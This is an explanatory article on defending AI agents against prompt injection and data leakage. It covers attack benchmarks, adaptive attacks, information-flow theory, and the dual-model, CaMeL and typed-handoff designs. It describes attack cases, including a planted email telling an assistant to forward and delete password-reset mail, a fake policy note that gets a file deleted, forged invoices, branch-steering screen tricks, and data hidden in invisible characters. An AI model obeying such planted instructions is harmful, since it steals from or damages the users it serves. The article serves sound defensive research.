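# Limiting information flow to protect AI systems from prompt injection and data leakage

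## Prompt injection, data leakage and the idea of restricting flow

Prompt injection is an attack on AI systems that read text from outside sources. An attacker plants instructions in a web page, an email or a document, and the language model that later reads it follows them instead of the user's. The attack is most serious for agents, which are language models that act through tools such as email, a browser or a command line. An agent that follows an attacker's instructions can delete files, spend money or exfiltrate private data, which means sending it to someone with no right to it.

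Many defences are meant to make the model harder to fool, such as training it on examples of attacks, wording its instructions carefully or putting a filter in front of it. Others are designed on the assumption that the model will sometimes be fooled anyway, and they restrict what can then pass between parts of the system or leave it. Computer scientists worked out most of the theory behind these restrictions between 1973 and 1982, for computers shared by users who did not trust one another.

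### Instructions and data in one stream

An email assistant might be able to read and search a user's mailbox, and to send, forward and delete messages. The mailbox holds years of private correspondence, along with anything that strangers send. Suppose the user asks for a summary of the unread mail. In one of the unread messages, an attacker tells the assistant that the user wants all password-reset emails forwarded to an outside address and then deleted from the inbox. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) uses a message of this kind as an illustration in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. If the assistant complies, the attacker can take over the user's other accounts, and the inbox shows no trace of the takeover.

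A language model may obey instructions in a stranger's email because it receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the email as one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts what comes next. Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's input separately, so that the database engine never interprets the input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that the analogy is misleading because a model only predicts the next token and has no equivalent of the parameterised query. He finds a closer comparison in the "confused deputy", a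 program with high privileges that a less privileged party tricks into using them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but in his view a language model is inherently confusable, and designers should plan around that.

One obvious remedy is to mark the boundary in the prompt, with delimiters around the email and a warning to ignore any instructions inside. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, explain why this cannot amount to a guarantee. Attention, the mechanism by which a model lets one token influence another, still runs across the delimiters; they add tokens to the sequence without forcing any influence to zero. Alpay and Alpay call this annotation, and contrast it with enforcement, which removes the dangerous material before the model sees it or rejects a forbidden action afterwards. Their arithmetic makes the difference plain. Let *q* be the probability that a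 defence leaves the forbidden item (a secret, or the name of a banned action) visible to the model. The risk of a violation is then

*R* = *q* · *p*(open) + (1 − *q*) · *p*(closed),

where *p*(open) is the chance of a violation when the item is visible and *p*(closed) the chance when it is not. For a warning in the prompt, *q* is 1, so everything rests on how the model happens to behave. Removing the item pushes *q* towards 0, and what remains is the chance that the model invents the forbidden string unaided. A separate check on the output that misses at most a fraction *r* of bad actions then multiplies the whole by at most *r*. Their tests look for exact marker strings, so a secret that leaks in paraphrase would escape the count.

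### Three conditions for data theft

Willison's "lethal trifecta" lists the three conditions an attacker needs to steal data through an agent. The agent must have access to private data, take in content that an attacker can write, and be able to communicate with the outside. The email assistant meets all three with a single tool.

The theft fails if any one of these three conditions is missing. An assistant that sees only the stranger's message has nothing worth stealing. An assistant that reads only the user's own notes never receives the attacker's instruction. An assistant that cannot send anything out may still collect every password-reset email in the mailbox, but it cannot pass them to the attacker. The list is useful to a designer because these protections do not depend on the model recognising the attack.

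A tool that makes a web request, loads an image or shows the user a link to click can meet the outside-communication condition, because the web address can carry stolen text. Willison lists seventeen exploits of this general type against commercial products between April 2023 and June 2025, and reports that vendors fixed nearly all of them, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. That helps only where one vendor controls the whole product. Users who connect tools from several sources can create the trifecta themselves without noticing.

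The list also covers only data theft. Even if the assistant cannot send data out, a hostile message can still get it to delete the user's mail. David C relays a broader rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A stranger has no right to forward or delete the user's messages, so an assistant should not have that right while reading a stranger's message.

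### What filters and training leave open

If a filter caught every hostile message, there would be little need to restrict information flow. Many of the published measurements of how well filters work come from one benchmark.

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built simulated workplaces in which an agent handles email and calendars, a Slack workspace, travel bookings or a bank account. Each of the four settings has a set of legitimate user tasks and a set of attacker goals, and the benchmark pairs every task with every goal in its setting. The first version had 97 user tasks and 629 such pairs. Attack text sits where an outsider could plausibly have put it, for instance in the body of an email. Fixed code then inspects the state of the simulated world (did the money move?), because a language model acting as judge could fall for the same injection. Debenedetti and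 colleagues report three numbers:

- benign utility, the share of user tasks that the agent completes with no attack present;
- utility under attack, the share of task-and-attack pairs in which it completes the user's task with no side effects from the attack;
- targeted attack success rate, the share of pairs in which the attacker's goal comes about.

By June 2026 the benchmark had grown to more than 900 pairs, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026).

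AgentDojo is designed to let people add new attacks, but many defenders ran only the stock attacks and stopped when they saw a success rate near zero. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) shows how much such testing can miss. It tested 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks (in which the user is the attacker), using attacks adapted to each defence's design. The automated attacks repeatedly propose candidate texts, score how close each comes to the goal, and use the most promising ones to write the next batch. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

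Every method failed against adaptive attacks. Two prompt-based defences, one that marks off text with delimiters and one that repeats the user's request after the untrusted content, let through as little as 1% of AgentDojo's standard attacks but over 95% of the adaptive ones. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, let through 2% of the standard attacks and 96% of the adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks also beat three of four stand-alone detectors more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. One successful attack was a note saying that, under a new company policy, staff must log each calendar change by deleting a certain temporary file. Because nothing in the note looks like an attack, a detector strict enough to catch it would also have to flag a good deal of ordinary office mail.

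A cleverer defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a harmless request to summarise, and raises an alarm if the same tool calls appear in both runs. An attacker who knew the design beat it 95% of the time with text that told any system writing a summary to ignore the injected instructions. On a subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human participants in an online contest collectively succeeded on every scenario. Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are worth having because they use few resources and stop unsophisticated attacks.

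Those results are a year old, and models have improved since. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan AI, in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models. Some attacks succeeded against every model, but the success rate per attempt ranged from only 0.5% to 8.5%. By autumn 2026, attacks carried over from that contest succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

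In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested how well models resist prompt injection. Their attacker is a swarm of 16 AI agents in eight teams, which share notes and a leaderboard and can test up to 320 candidate injections per scenario. Across 100 scenarios, the most robust target, Gemini 4 Argon, held out in 87% over the first 150 tries and in 66% over the full budget. Gemini 3.8 Flash held out in 10%, and three open-weight models, including Kimi K3, held out in 1%. The attacker's strength mattered a great deal. Within 150 tries, Gemini 4 Argon held out in more than 96% of scenarios against swarms running on weaker models, compared with 87% against a swarm running on Gemini 4 Argon itself.

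These figures may overstate the risk a little, because the researchers switched off the defences that normally surround the Gemini models and tested only harmless goals, such as recording someone's blood pressure when the user had asked to book a tutoring session. A model might refuse to forward password resets even if it would record a blood pressure reading. In 2024 Debenedetti and colleagues found that attacks rarely worked when the goal looked especially sensitive. But Kurakin and colleagues argue that an attacker can combine harmless-looking steps to produce a harmful result, and they conclude that hardening the model should not be the only defence.

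*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected injections that a deployed browser agent had met on real sites. Replayed word for word, these succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the model. When an automated attacker had up to 64 attempts to revise them, they succeeded on 30.66% to 95.41%. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the general-purpose models prompted to act as detectors, wrongly flagged about 14% to 15% of clean pages, while a small detector trained for the job wrongly flagged 1.35% to 7.40%. Models also often followed injections they could recognise. In 74% of the cases where a model obeyed an injection, the same model had flagged that page as an attack in a separate test.

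A low success rate per attempt offers limited protection, because an attacker can easily send more emails. At 0.5% per attempt, the lowest rate in the Gray Swan competition, the probability that at least one of 500 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 92%. This is only a rough guide because real attempts are not independent, but an attacker who learns from failures should do better than the formula predicts. The drop from 87% to 66% in the swarm experiment shows that persistence helps the attacker even against the strongest model tested.

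### Confinement, labels and noninterference

A designer who accepts all this has to treat the model as a component that someone else may control at any moment. Computer security researchers have called this the confinement problem for half a century. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs another party's program, the "service", on private data and needs to be sure that it passes none of the data to the service's owner.

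Blocking the obvious routes, such as files and messages that the service's owner can read, is fairly straightforward. The bill is harder to block because the owner must receive a copy to get paid, and a dishonest service can hide customer data in the amount it charges. Restricting the form of the bill reduces the leak to what Lampson calls "a few bits or tens of bits". Eliminating the leak requires a more drastic rule, under which the customer calculates the bill from published prices and the owner may only accept or refuse it.

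Lampson sorts the ways data can leak into storage that an outsider can read, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which nobody intended as channels. One covert channel is the load a program puts on a shared machine, which another program can observe. The simplest safe rule forbids a confined program to call any other program, but Lampson dismisses it as impractical. A weaker rule requires any program it calls to be either confined or trusted. The confined program must also keep no memory between calls, or it could store the data and leak it later. Where closing a covert channel would take too many resources, Lampson would instead limit how much data it can carry.

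The email assistant closely resembles the service in this picture, and each legitimate reply it writes resembles the bill, because it has to be sent and could contain hidden information. The main difference is that Lampson's service was untrustworthy from the start, while the assistant becomes untrustworthy when it reads a malicious message. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) restates the guarantee that still holds when a channel has to stay open, which is that the owner learns at most the capacity of the channel times the number of messages, though a single well-chosen bit may still do great harm.

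Confinement deals with one untrusted program, but a larger system needs a rule for every piece of data. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) supplies one. Every item carries a label, called a security class. The designer specifies which flows the system permits, writing A → B when information in class A may flow into class B. When a computation combines items from A and B, the result takes the lowest class that both may flow into, written A ⊕ B. In Denning's example, a system holds medical, financial and criminal records. A document that draws on someone's medical and financial records carries both labels and may go only to a place cleared for both. If A may flow to B and B to C, then A may flow to C, so checking each step separately is enough to ensure that the whole chain is permitted.

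Information can move without being copied. In Denning's example, "if *a* = 0 then *b* := 0", *b* starts as a nonzero value. Anyone who looks at *b* afterwards learns whether *a* was zero, even when the assignment never happens. An email assistant that sends a routine reply only when the mailbox mentions a merger leaks information in the same way, without quoting any private mail. Labels can express trust as well as secrecy. *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) treats information flow as central to confidentiality and applicable to integrity too. Integrity rules forbid flows from untrusted data to anything the system relies on. The summary in the running example draws on private mail and on a stranger's message, so it should count as both secret and untrusted.

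Labels are a mechanism, and it helps to have a separate statement of what a mechanism should achieve. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, gave the standard one, noninterference. Let *w* be any sequence of commands that the users of a system issue, and let *w*ᵤ be what user *u* sees at the end of it. Take a group of users G and write P(*w*) for the same sequence with every command from G deleted. Then G does not interfere with a second group G′ if, for every sequence *w* and every user *u* in G′,

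*w*ᵤ = P(*w*)ᵤ.

The definition requires that the second group see exactly what it would have seen if the first had done nothing. It does not depend on how an attack works, so it covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

Applied strictly, the restriction would also stop the email assistant from doing its job, because a summary of the unread mail has to depend on that mail, including the stranger's message. Alpay and Alpay therefore use a looser version that allows some influence and bans the rest. If an attacker swaps a harmless message for a hostile one that carries the same permitted information, the probability of a forbidden outcome must not change by more than a small amount ε. Deciding which information to permit is the hard part in practice.

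### Counting bits, inbound and outbound

In Lampson's "few bits or tens of bits", a bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely possibilities. Someone who receives one of *k* possible messages learns at most log₂ *k* bits, and *n* such messages carry at most *n* · log₂ *k*. A yes-or-no answer can carry up to one bit, a choice among eight categories up to three, and a bill in whole dollars between $1 and $1,000 just under ten. Free text can carry far more, about 475 bits for 100 characters drawn from 26 letters and a space.

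The formula gives an upper limit whatever code the sender and receiver have agreed on, but only if *k* counts everything the receiver can tell apart, including silence if the sender may stay silent. Information can also leak across several messages. A six-digit login code holds just under 20 bits, so 20 yes-or-no answers, or seven choices among eight categories, are enough to reveal it.

Limits of this kind can sit on either side of the model. An inbound limit protects the integrity of the system's actions by restricting what untrusted text can influence. If the component that reads the stranger's message can return only one of eight categories, such as "invoice" or "newsletter", the attacker can get the message misfiled, but the request to forward password resets cannot reach the part of the system that sends mail. An outbound limit protects confidentiality by restricting where private data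 can go, or how much of it can leave. If the assistant can write only to addresses the user has approved in advance, the forwarding fails even when the attacker has complete control of the model.

Neither the inbound nor the outbound limit can replace the other. With only the outbound limit, the hostile message can still get the user's mail deleted. With only the inbound limit, the assistant can still paste something confidential into a reply to an honest colleague, even with no attacker involved. Some attacks need neither a leak nor a tool call the user hasn't allowed, such as one that makes the assistant misreport the morning's mail in a summary for its user. Chen and colleagues found that adapted attacks against Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded 7.90% of the time when they aimed to change what the agent does, and 40.57% of the time when they aimed to change only what it tells the user.

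## Keeping the model that acts away from untrusted text

The email assistant is vulnerable because the same model reads the stranger's message and decides what to do next. A strict inbound limit splits this job between a model that reads the mail but cannot act and a model that chooses the actions without ever reading the mail. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) describes such a design. Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind built CaMeL, a more elaborate system based on it.

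### Two models and a controller

In Willison's design, the planner takes the user's request and chooses actions, using the assistant's tools. The reader processes anything an outsider might have written. It has no tools, and Willison assumes that it could "go rogue at any moment". The two are connected by a controller, which is ordinary software with no language model. The controller deals with the user, runs the tools, calls both models and stores their results.

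Free text from the reader must never reach the planner. A hostile email can make the reader produce a "summary" that is itself an injection, and reading that summary would be no safer for the planner than reading the email. The planner still needs a way to refer to the email, so the controller keeps each piece of untrusted text in an opaque variable, a named container that the planner can pass on without seeing its contents.

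Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email, which happens to be the stranger's message about password resets. The request goes through these steps:

1. The controller gives the user's request to the planner.
2. The planner asks for the latest email and names a variable, VAR1, to hold it.
3. The controller fetches the email and stores it in VAR1. The planner learns only that VAR1 now has something in it.
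4. The planner asks for the reader to summarise VAR1.
5. The controller puts the text of the email into the reader's prompt and runs the reader. No other model ever processes the attacker's words.
6. The controller stores the reader's output in VAR2 and tells the planner that the summary is ready.
7. The planner asks for VAR2 to appear on the user's screen, and the controller displays it.

The attacker's instruction to forward the password resets reaches only the reader, which cannot forward anything. If the reader follows the instruction, it can at most write something misleading into VAR2.

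The user will still read VAR2, though, so an attacker can use the summary to misreport the email or to persuade the user to help with an attack. Willison imagines a summary with instructions to copy a block of scrambled text, which is really private data, and paste it into an attacker's website. Links and images can also carry data out, so he would restrict them to approved sites. The design also treats everything the user enters as trusted, so a user who pastes a hostile web page into the request exposes the planner to it.

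Willison allows one exception to the ban on passing the reader's output to the planner. If the reader only chooses from a fixed list of categories, ordinary code can check that its answer is on the list before passing it to the planner. Later designers have extended this idea considerably.

He called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes the assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planner undoes the protection. He still thought it better than asking the user to approve every action, because people soon learn to click "OK" without looking.

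### CaMeL's plans and tags

Google DeepMind's researchers found a flaw that Willison had missed in the two-model design. Willison (2025) describes their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and adds that the meeting notes contain Bob's email address and the document's name. The planner correctly decides to find the notes, have the reader extract the address and the name, fetch the document and send it. But an attacker who can write in the notes can make the reader return a different address. The assistant then takes the actions the user wanted, but sends the document to the attacker.

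CaMeL keeps the planner and the reader. It adds a complete plan, written as code, and a set of tags on the data.

The planner writes the plan in a cut-down version of Python before any untrusted data arrives. The researchers chose Python because language models write it well, and they cut it down so that their own interpreter could control everything a plan does. The interpreter runs the program, calling the tools and the reader as functions. For a request to find Bob's address in the last email and remind him about a meeting, the program needs three calls. The first fetches the email, the second has the reader return text in the form of an email address, and the third sends the reminder to that address.

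Every value passes through the interpreter, so the interpreter can record where each one came from. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the two kinds of tag that CaMeL attaches to a value, which CaMeL's designers call capabilities. One lists the value's sources and the other lists who may see it. When the reader extracts an address from an email, the address inherits the email's tags. Just before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function that takes the tool, its arguments and their tags and returns "allow" or "deny".

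In the reminder example, the policy for sending email could allow any recipient the user already trusts. If the address came from an email and is unknown, the system can ask the user to approve it. A policy can also check that the recipient is allowed to see a document before it is sent, which protects confidentiality even when an attacker had no part in choosing the address.

Schneier (2025), in *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security*, thought CaMeL looked like an important advance and quoted a press report that stressed that it treats models as untrusted components. The design can also improve privacy. Extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so the model that reads the mail can be small and run on the user's own computer. The company that runs the planner then receives the request but none of the mail.

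The drawback is that someone has to write the policies and keep them up to date. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, point out that CaMeL's security depends on the tags and on each tool's policy being correct and complete. Researchers have found gaps in how CaMeL tracks the tags. When a policy leaves the decision to the user, approval fatigue becomes a problem again. Willison admits that after two decades in application security he still has trouble thinking through such policies.

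### Six patterns for building agents

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) collected six ways to build an agent so that untrusted text cannot trigger harmful actions. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current kinds of language model can offer reliable guarantees, so each pattern gives up some generality.

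| Pattern | What the acting model receives | What hostile text can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The user's request, but no results from its actions | Nothing, unless it is in the request |
| Plan then execute | Tool results, but only after it has fixed its list of actions | The details of those actions, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | One restricted answer per document, such as yes or no | The answer about the document it appears in |
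| Dual model | The names of opaque variables | The contents of the variables |
| Code then execute | The user's request, from which it writes a program | The values in the program and the branch it takes |
| Context minimisation | The user's request, which the system deletes before the model writes its reply | The first action, but not the wording of the reply |

Willison proposed the dual-model pattern. CaMeL is the example of code-then-execute, the most extreme form of both the dual-model and plan-then-execute patterns. Map-reduce is a simple case of the dual-model pattern. To collect this month's invoices, an agent can run a separate reader on each file and have it report only whether the file is an invoice. An attacker can get a hostile file wrongly included, but could also have got a file included by sending a real invoice. Context minimisation addresses a different threat, a hostile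 user. If a customer tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount, the system can turn the request into a database query and delete the customer's words before the chatbot answers.

Plan-then-execute offers limited protection because the model that fills in the details of each action has read the untrusted text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a desktop assistant that commits in advance to searching for files and moving them. An injection cannot add a third action, but it can make the assistant search for sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. A fixed list of actions therefore gives the user less protection when the actions are broad.

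They also analyse an email and calendar assistant much like the one in the running example. They argue that for most requests, the actions and their order don't have to depend on what the emails say, so fixing both in advance should only slightly reduce the assistant's usefulness. A plan would need some flexibility, since a request to tell "my regular collaborators" about a holiday means sending an unknown number of emails to unknown people. But an attacker can still influence who receives an email and what it says. If the user asks for a reply to a malicious email, the assistant may include private data in invisible characters, which even a user who checks the draft carefully could miss.

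Willison (2025), in a commentary also titled *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, advises designers to treat everything a model produces after reading an attacker's text as if the attacker had written it. In the dual-model pattern, this includes an innocent-looking address that the model that reads untrusted text has extracted from an email.

### No new actions, but possibly wrong values

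Separating the planner from the reader provides control-flow integrity but not data-flow security. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) define control-flow integrity as a guarantee that the planner alone determines which functions run, in what order and under what conditions. Data-flow security would also prevent untrusted data from manipulating the arguments of those functions or the values that determine whether those conditions are met.

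The guarantee can be stated exactly for a system that plans everything in advance. Let *u* be the user's request, *T* the descriptions of the available tools and *d* all the untrusted data encountered while the plan runs. The planner produces a plan π from *u* and *T* alone. Whatever *d* contains, the interpreter's tool calls always follow a path through π. Someone who controls *d* may be able to choose the path, the arguments and the number of times a loop repeats, but cannot add a call that π lacks. In Goguen and Meseguer's terms, that person does not interfere with the plan but does interfere with its results.

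A payment shows how much this leaves open. Suppose the user asks the assistant to pay the invoice that Acme sent this morning, and the planner writes this program:

```
message = latest_email(sender="Acme")
bill = ask_reader("Find the account number and the amount due", message)
send_money(to=bill.account, amount=bill.amount)
```

The latest email is a forgery in Acme's name, with the attacker's account number on the invoice. The reader returns that number and the money goes to the attacker, even though the program has run exactly as written. Training a model to ignore injected instructions would not help, because the invoice may contain none, as Girrens and Wang note of data-flow attacks in general. Even a model that no injection could fool would return the account number on the invoice.

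CaMeL can stop this payment. It tags the account number as coming from an email, and a payment policy can block payments to such account numbers or require the user's approval. However, the account number on a genuine invoice emailed by Acme would get the same tag, so the policy would have to block both payments or ask the user about both. A user who has approved fifty genuine invoices may well approve the forged one. A better plan would take only the amount from the invoice and get the account number from the user's own list of payees. A forger could then change how much Acme receives but could not send the money to another account.

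Girrens and Wang built an agent whose label checks they could switch off, to measure how much a fixed plan contributes by itself. The planner writes one complete plan per request and never receives the results. With the checks off, attacks succeeded in four of 949 attack runs on AgentDojo (0.4%), all in the banking setting, and the agent completed 53.0% of its tasks without attacks. With the checks on, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 29.0% of its tasks. The checks stopped about half of all runs, usually because the plan gave an untrusted result to a tool that required trusted input.

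The 0.4% is weak evidence about forged invoices because Girrens and Wang used one of AgentDojo's stock attacks, which plants instructions for extra actions, and a fixed plan rules those out. The fall from 53.0% to 29.0% is more informative. Many ordinary errands require the assistant to act on something it has just read, and a strict rule about sources treats those errands the same way as the fraud.

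The isolation also has a gap, because the planner has to read the names and descriptions of the tools it can use, and an outside company may have written those. A malicious description could influence the plan before any tool runs. An earlier system, ACE, avoids this by having a model work out from the request alone which tools the task should need. The planner writes its plan for those imaginary tools, and a separate step then looks for installed tools that match. When Girrens and Wang tried this with the label checks off, about three quarters of runs failed because the matching step found nothing suitable, and the agent completed only 14.1% of its tasks.

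### Planning for a screen the planner cannot see

Researchers have since adapted CaMeL to groups of cooperating agents and to computer-use agents, which control a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Computer-use agents seem a poor fit for the design because they normally look at the screen before choosing each action, and CaMeL's planner cannot see the screen.

Foerster and colleagues argue that what appears on a screen is more predictable than it seems. Their system, CaMeL-NOVA, has the planner write a program with a branch for each situation it can foresee. At each step, the reader, in this case a model that can interpret images, describes the current screen. A second call checks the description against a condition the planner wrote in advance, such as "a cookie notice is visible". The interpreter then follows the matching branch and clicks where the reader has located the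 right button.

These plans are much longer than the ones CaMeL writes for AgentDojo, where each tool has a clear purpose, such as sending an email. Those average 4.9 tool calls and 3.7 branches. On OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in real desktop applications, CaMeL-NOVA's plans average 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, and each run uses about half of the plan. The longer plans solve more tasks. On 60 tasks with UI-TARS, a small open model, as the reader, CaMeL-NOVA solved 35 in three tries, compared with 11 for CaMeL with an ordinary planning prompt.

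To measure how much the isolation reduces performance, Foerster and colleagues first ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 with no defence and a limit of 15 steps. It solved 109 tasks. With Claude as its reader, CaMeL-NOVA solved 31 of these (28.4%) with one try at each, and 62 (56.9%) with five tries at each and a perfect judge to choose the best. The paper's claim that the system keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance uses the higher figure. Nobody has built such a judge, so for now a user would get something closer to the lower figure. That figure may slightly exaggerate the loss, since an undefended agent that solved a task once would not solve it every time.

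The paper also reports a gain of up to 19% for small models, but this gain disappears when the defended and undefended models get the same number of tries. Undefended UI-TARS scores 24.4% on the whole benchmark with one try, while UI-TARS with CaMeL-NOVA scores 29.0% with three. With one try, the defended score works out to about 22%, which is still a small loss for such a strong restriction.

Performance depends mostly on the planner. On the same 60 tasks, with five tries, three very different readers scored within 3.3 percentage points of one another. Swapping the planner made a much larger difference. On 17 tasks, GPT-5 solved 12 and eight other models solved between 4 and 10. All of these models are from 2025, and Foerster and colleagues expect isolation to reduce performance less as models get better at planning.

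CaMeL-NOVA used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. The researchers also adapted Fides, a related system that calls its planner at every step while hiding the results of earlier steps in variables. The adapted version solved about as many tasks but used 29.6 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, because each call repeats the whole history. Running each of 17 tasks five times cost $5.40 with CaMeL-NOVA and $76.07 with Fides.

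### Steering a plan down the wrong branch

A plan with many branches gives an attacker a new target. The attacker cannot add a branch, but can show false information to the model that reads untrusted content so that the interpreter takes a harmful branch already in the plan. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. On average, 24.2 of the 39.7 branches in a CaMeL-NOVA plan depend on what a model reports about the screen, compared with 1.9 of 3.7 in an AgentDojo plan.

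CaMeL usually protects against false values with policies, but these help little here. A policy can restrict "send email" because that action always does the same thing, whereas "click at this point" could log in, delete a file or confirm a payment, depending on what is on the screen. Foerster and colleagues therefore left policies out and tested two checks on the reader's reports.

Both attacks assume that the attacker controls only part of a web page, such as an advertisement, and can guess roughly what the plan will do. One imitates a routine notice that almost every browsing plan is ready to dismiss, so the agent clicks on it and ends up on the attacker's site. The other alters an image so that the model reading the page picks the wrong item and gives a plausible reason for its choice.

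In the first check, another model compares the reader's answer with the page's underlying structure, which may label an area as an advertisement. This check caught 6 out of 10 attacks that used the simpler version of the false notice. It failed when the attacker could also write that part of the structure, because the label then disappeared.

The second check adds an independent model that also examines the screenshot. It caught 5 out of 10 attacks of the more advanced kind and had trouble telling false notices from real ones. The altered image got past it even when the researchers set it to favour security and accept many false alarms. The reader's wrong answer fitted the request and came with a sensible explanation, so the checking model found no mismatch.

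On 17 harmless tasks, the first check raised 4 false alarms and the second raised 3, nearly all over genuine cookie notices. With both checks, the agent used 6.57 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. These are small samples, but each check is in effect another filter and has the usual weaknesses of one.

Foerster and colleagues reply that control-flow integrity is still worth having, since it removes a whole class of attacks. No text or image can make the agent do something that the plan leaves out, however badly it fools the reader. They rank an attacker's remaining goals by how much has to go right:

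- Sending the agent to a hostile site, or making the task fail, takes a single false report about something that most plans look for.
- Diverting a payment requires a plan that already includes a payment. The attacker must also falsify at least two reports consistently, such as the recipient's details and the location of the confirm button, while the agent is logged in.
- Stealing data requires a plan that both reads something and sends something, and the attacker must corrupt both steps.
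- Adding an action that the plan does not contain is impossible.

The ranking is persuasive for an agent with narrow tools. It is less reassuring for an agent that clicks, because "no new actions" then means only that the agent makes no clicks outside the plan, and the attacker may be able to choose where a planned click lands. The desktop assistant that can search for and move files has the same weakness. A user or another program can at least inspect a written plan before the agent starts.

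Designs of this kind cannot handle some tasks. If the user asks the assistant to carry out the steps a colleague listed in an email, the right actions depend on text that the planner must not read. The planner can prepare for a few likely possibilities, but it cannot follow an arbitrary list without giving up the isolation.

### Checking a plan before it runs

CaMeL applies its policies to each tool call just before running it. If the last step of a long plan breaks a rule, CaMeL detects the violation only after running all the other steps. Policies on single calls also can't easily express rules about the whole run, such as "every incident ticket the agent opens must eventually be resolved or passed on". In September 2026, Nikolaou and colleagues addressed both problems with CaMeLoT, an extension that checks the plan before any tool runs.

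CaMeLoT turns the plan into a finite-state machine, which is a map of every point the program can reach and every move between those points. Each point on the map records the tool in use and whether its arguments come from a trusted source. As in Denning's model, labels combine, so one untrusted input makes the result untrusted. A model checker, which is a program that examines all the paths through such a map, then tests them against rules in temporal logic. In this notation, AG means "at every point on every path" and AF means "eventually, on every path". The rule that would catch the forged invoice is

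AG(*send_money* ⇒ ¬(*recipient_tainted* ∨ *amount_tainted*)),

which means that the agent must never send money when the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. The plan for paying Acme breaks this rule on its third line, and the model checker can establish that before the assistant has opened the email.

When a plan breaks a rule, the model checker produces a counterexample, a path that leads to the violation. CaMeLoT translates it into ordinary language and sends it to the planner to repair the plan, repeating the cycle until the plan passes or reaches the repair limit. Girrens and Wang left such a loop out of their own system because a planner that receives feedback could keep revising an unsafe plan until the checker accepts it. The danger seems smaller in CaMeLoT because a counterexample comes from the planner's own program and contains no untrusted data, and any revised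 plan must still satisfy every rule. However, the loop could lead the planner to a plan that exploits a gap in the rules.

Nikolaou and colleagues could express 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies as rules of this kind. They then ran both systems on the benchmark's 97 tasks without any attacks. In 22 tasks, the plan failed to do what the user wanted under either system. The systems agreed on 59 of the other 75, allowing 42 plans and blocking 17. Because there were no attacks, all 17 blocks stopped legitimate tasks.

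Another test used a security team's agent, which investigates alerts and can cut a computer off from the network. The researchers wrote one safe plan and seven unsafe versions of it. In one, the agent cuts off a computer before confirming that it is the right one, and in another it opens a ticket and never closes it. CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught only the one that involved an untrusted value. The comparison favored CaMeLoT because the researchers had deliberately picked rules that CaMeL cannot naturally express. CaMeLoT also caught unsafe plans that a model wrote when the user asked for them, including one in which a hurried user told the agent to skip the required approval.

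Checking a plan in advance means judging it before its data is known. A calendar entry's description may be trustworthy if the user wrote it and untrustworthy if someone else did, and CaMeLoT can't determine which before the agent fetches the entry. It treats every such value as untrusted, so it sometimes blocks a plan that would have been safe. It leaves most confidentiality checks to CaMeL, which performs them during the run, because the people allowed to see a calendar entry include its invitees, who can't be identified until the entry is opened.

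## Passing only numbers, yes-or-no answers and fixed choices

A planner that receives no information from an email cannot make decisions that depend on its contents. Willison's design already makes one exception by letting the reader pick an answer from a fixed list. In *Better Privilege Separation for Agents by Restricting Data Types*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) turn that exception into a general method called type-directed privilege separation. The reader processes untrusted text and can pass the planner only numbers, yes-or-no answers and preset choices. The researchers tested the method on three agents and published a revised version in 2026 with better results for the agent that had done worst.

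### Four types and no free text

A data type determines what kind of value a program will accept in a given place. Jacob and colleagues allow four types in the handoff: integers, decimal numbers, booleans (true or false) and choices from a finite list that the developer writes in advance. The reader can return several of these values at once. It can also still put free text into opaque variables, which the planner passes on without seeing the text.

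They argue that an injected instruction needs words, and none of the four types lets an attacker supply their own, so rewording the attack doesn't help. Ordinary code checks that each value has the right form and rejects anything else, so no model has to judge whether a text looks hostile.

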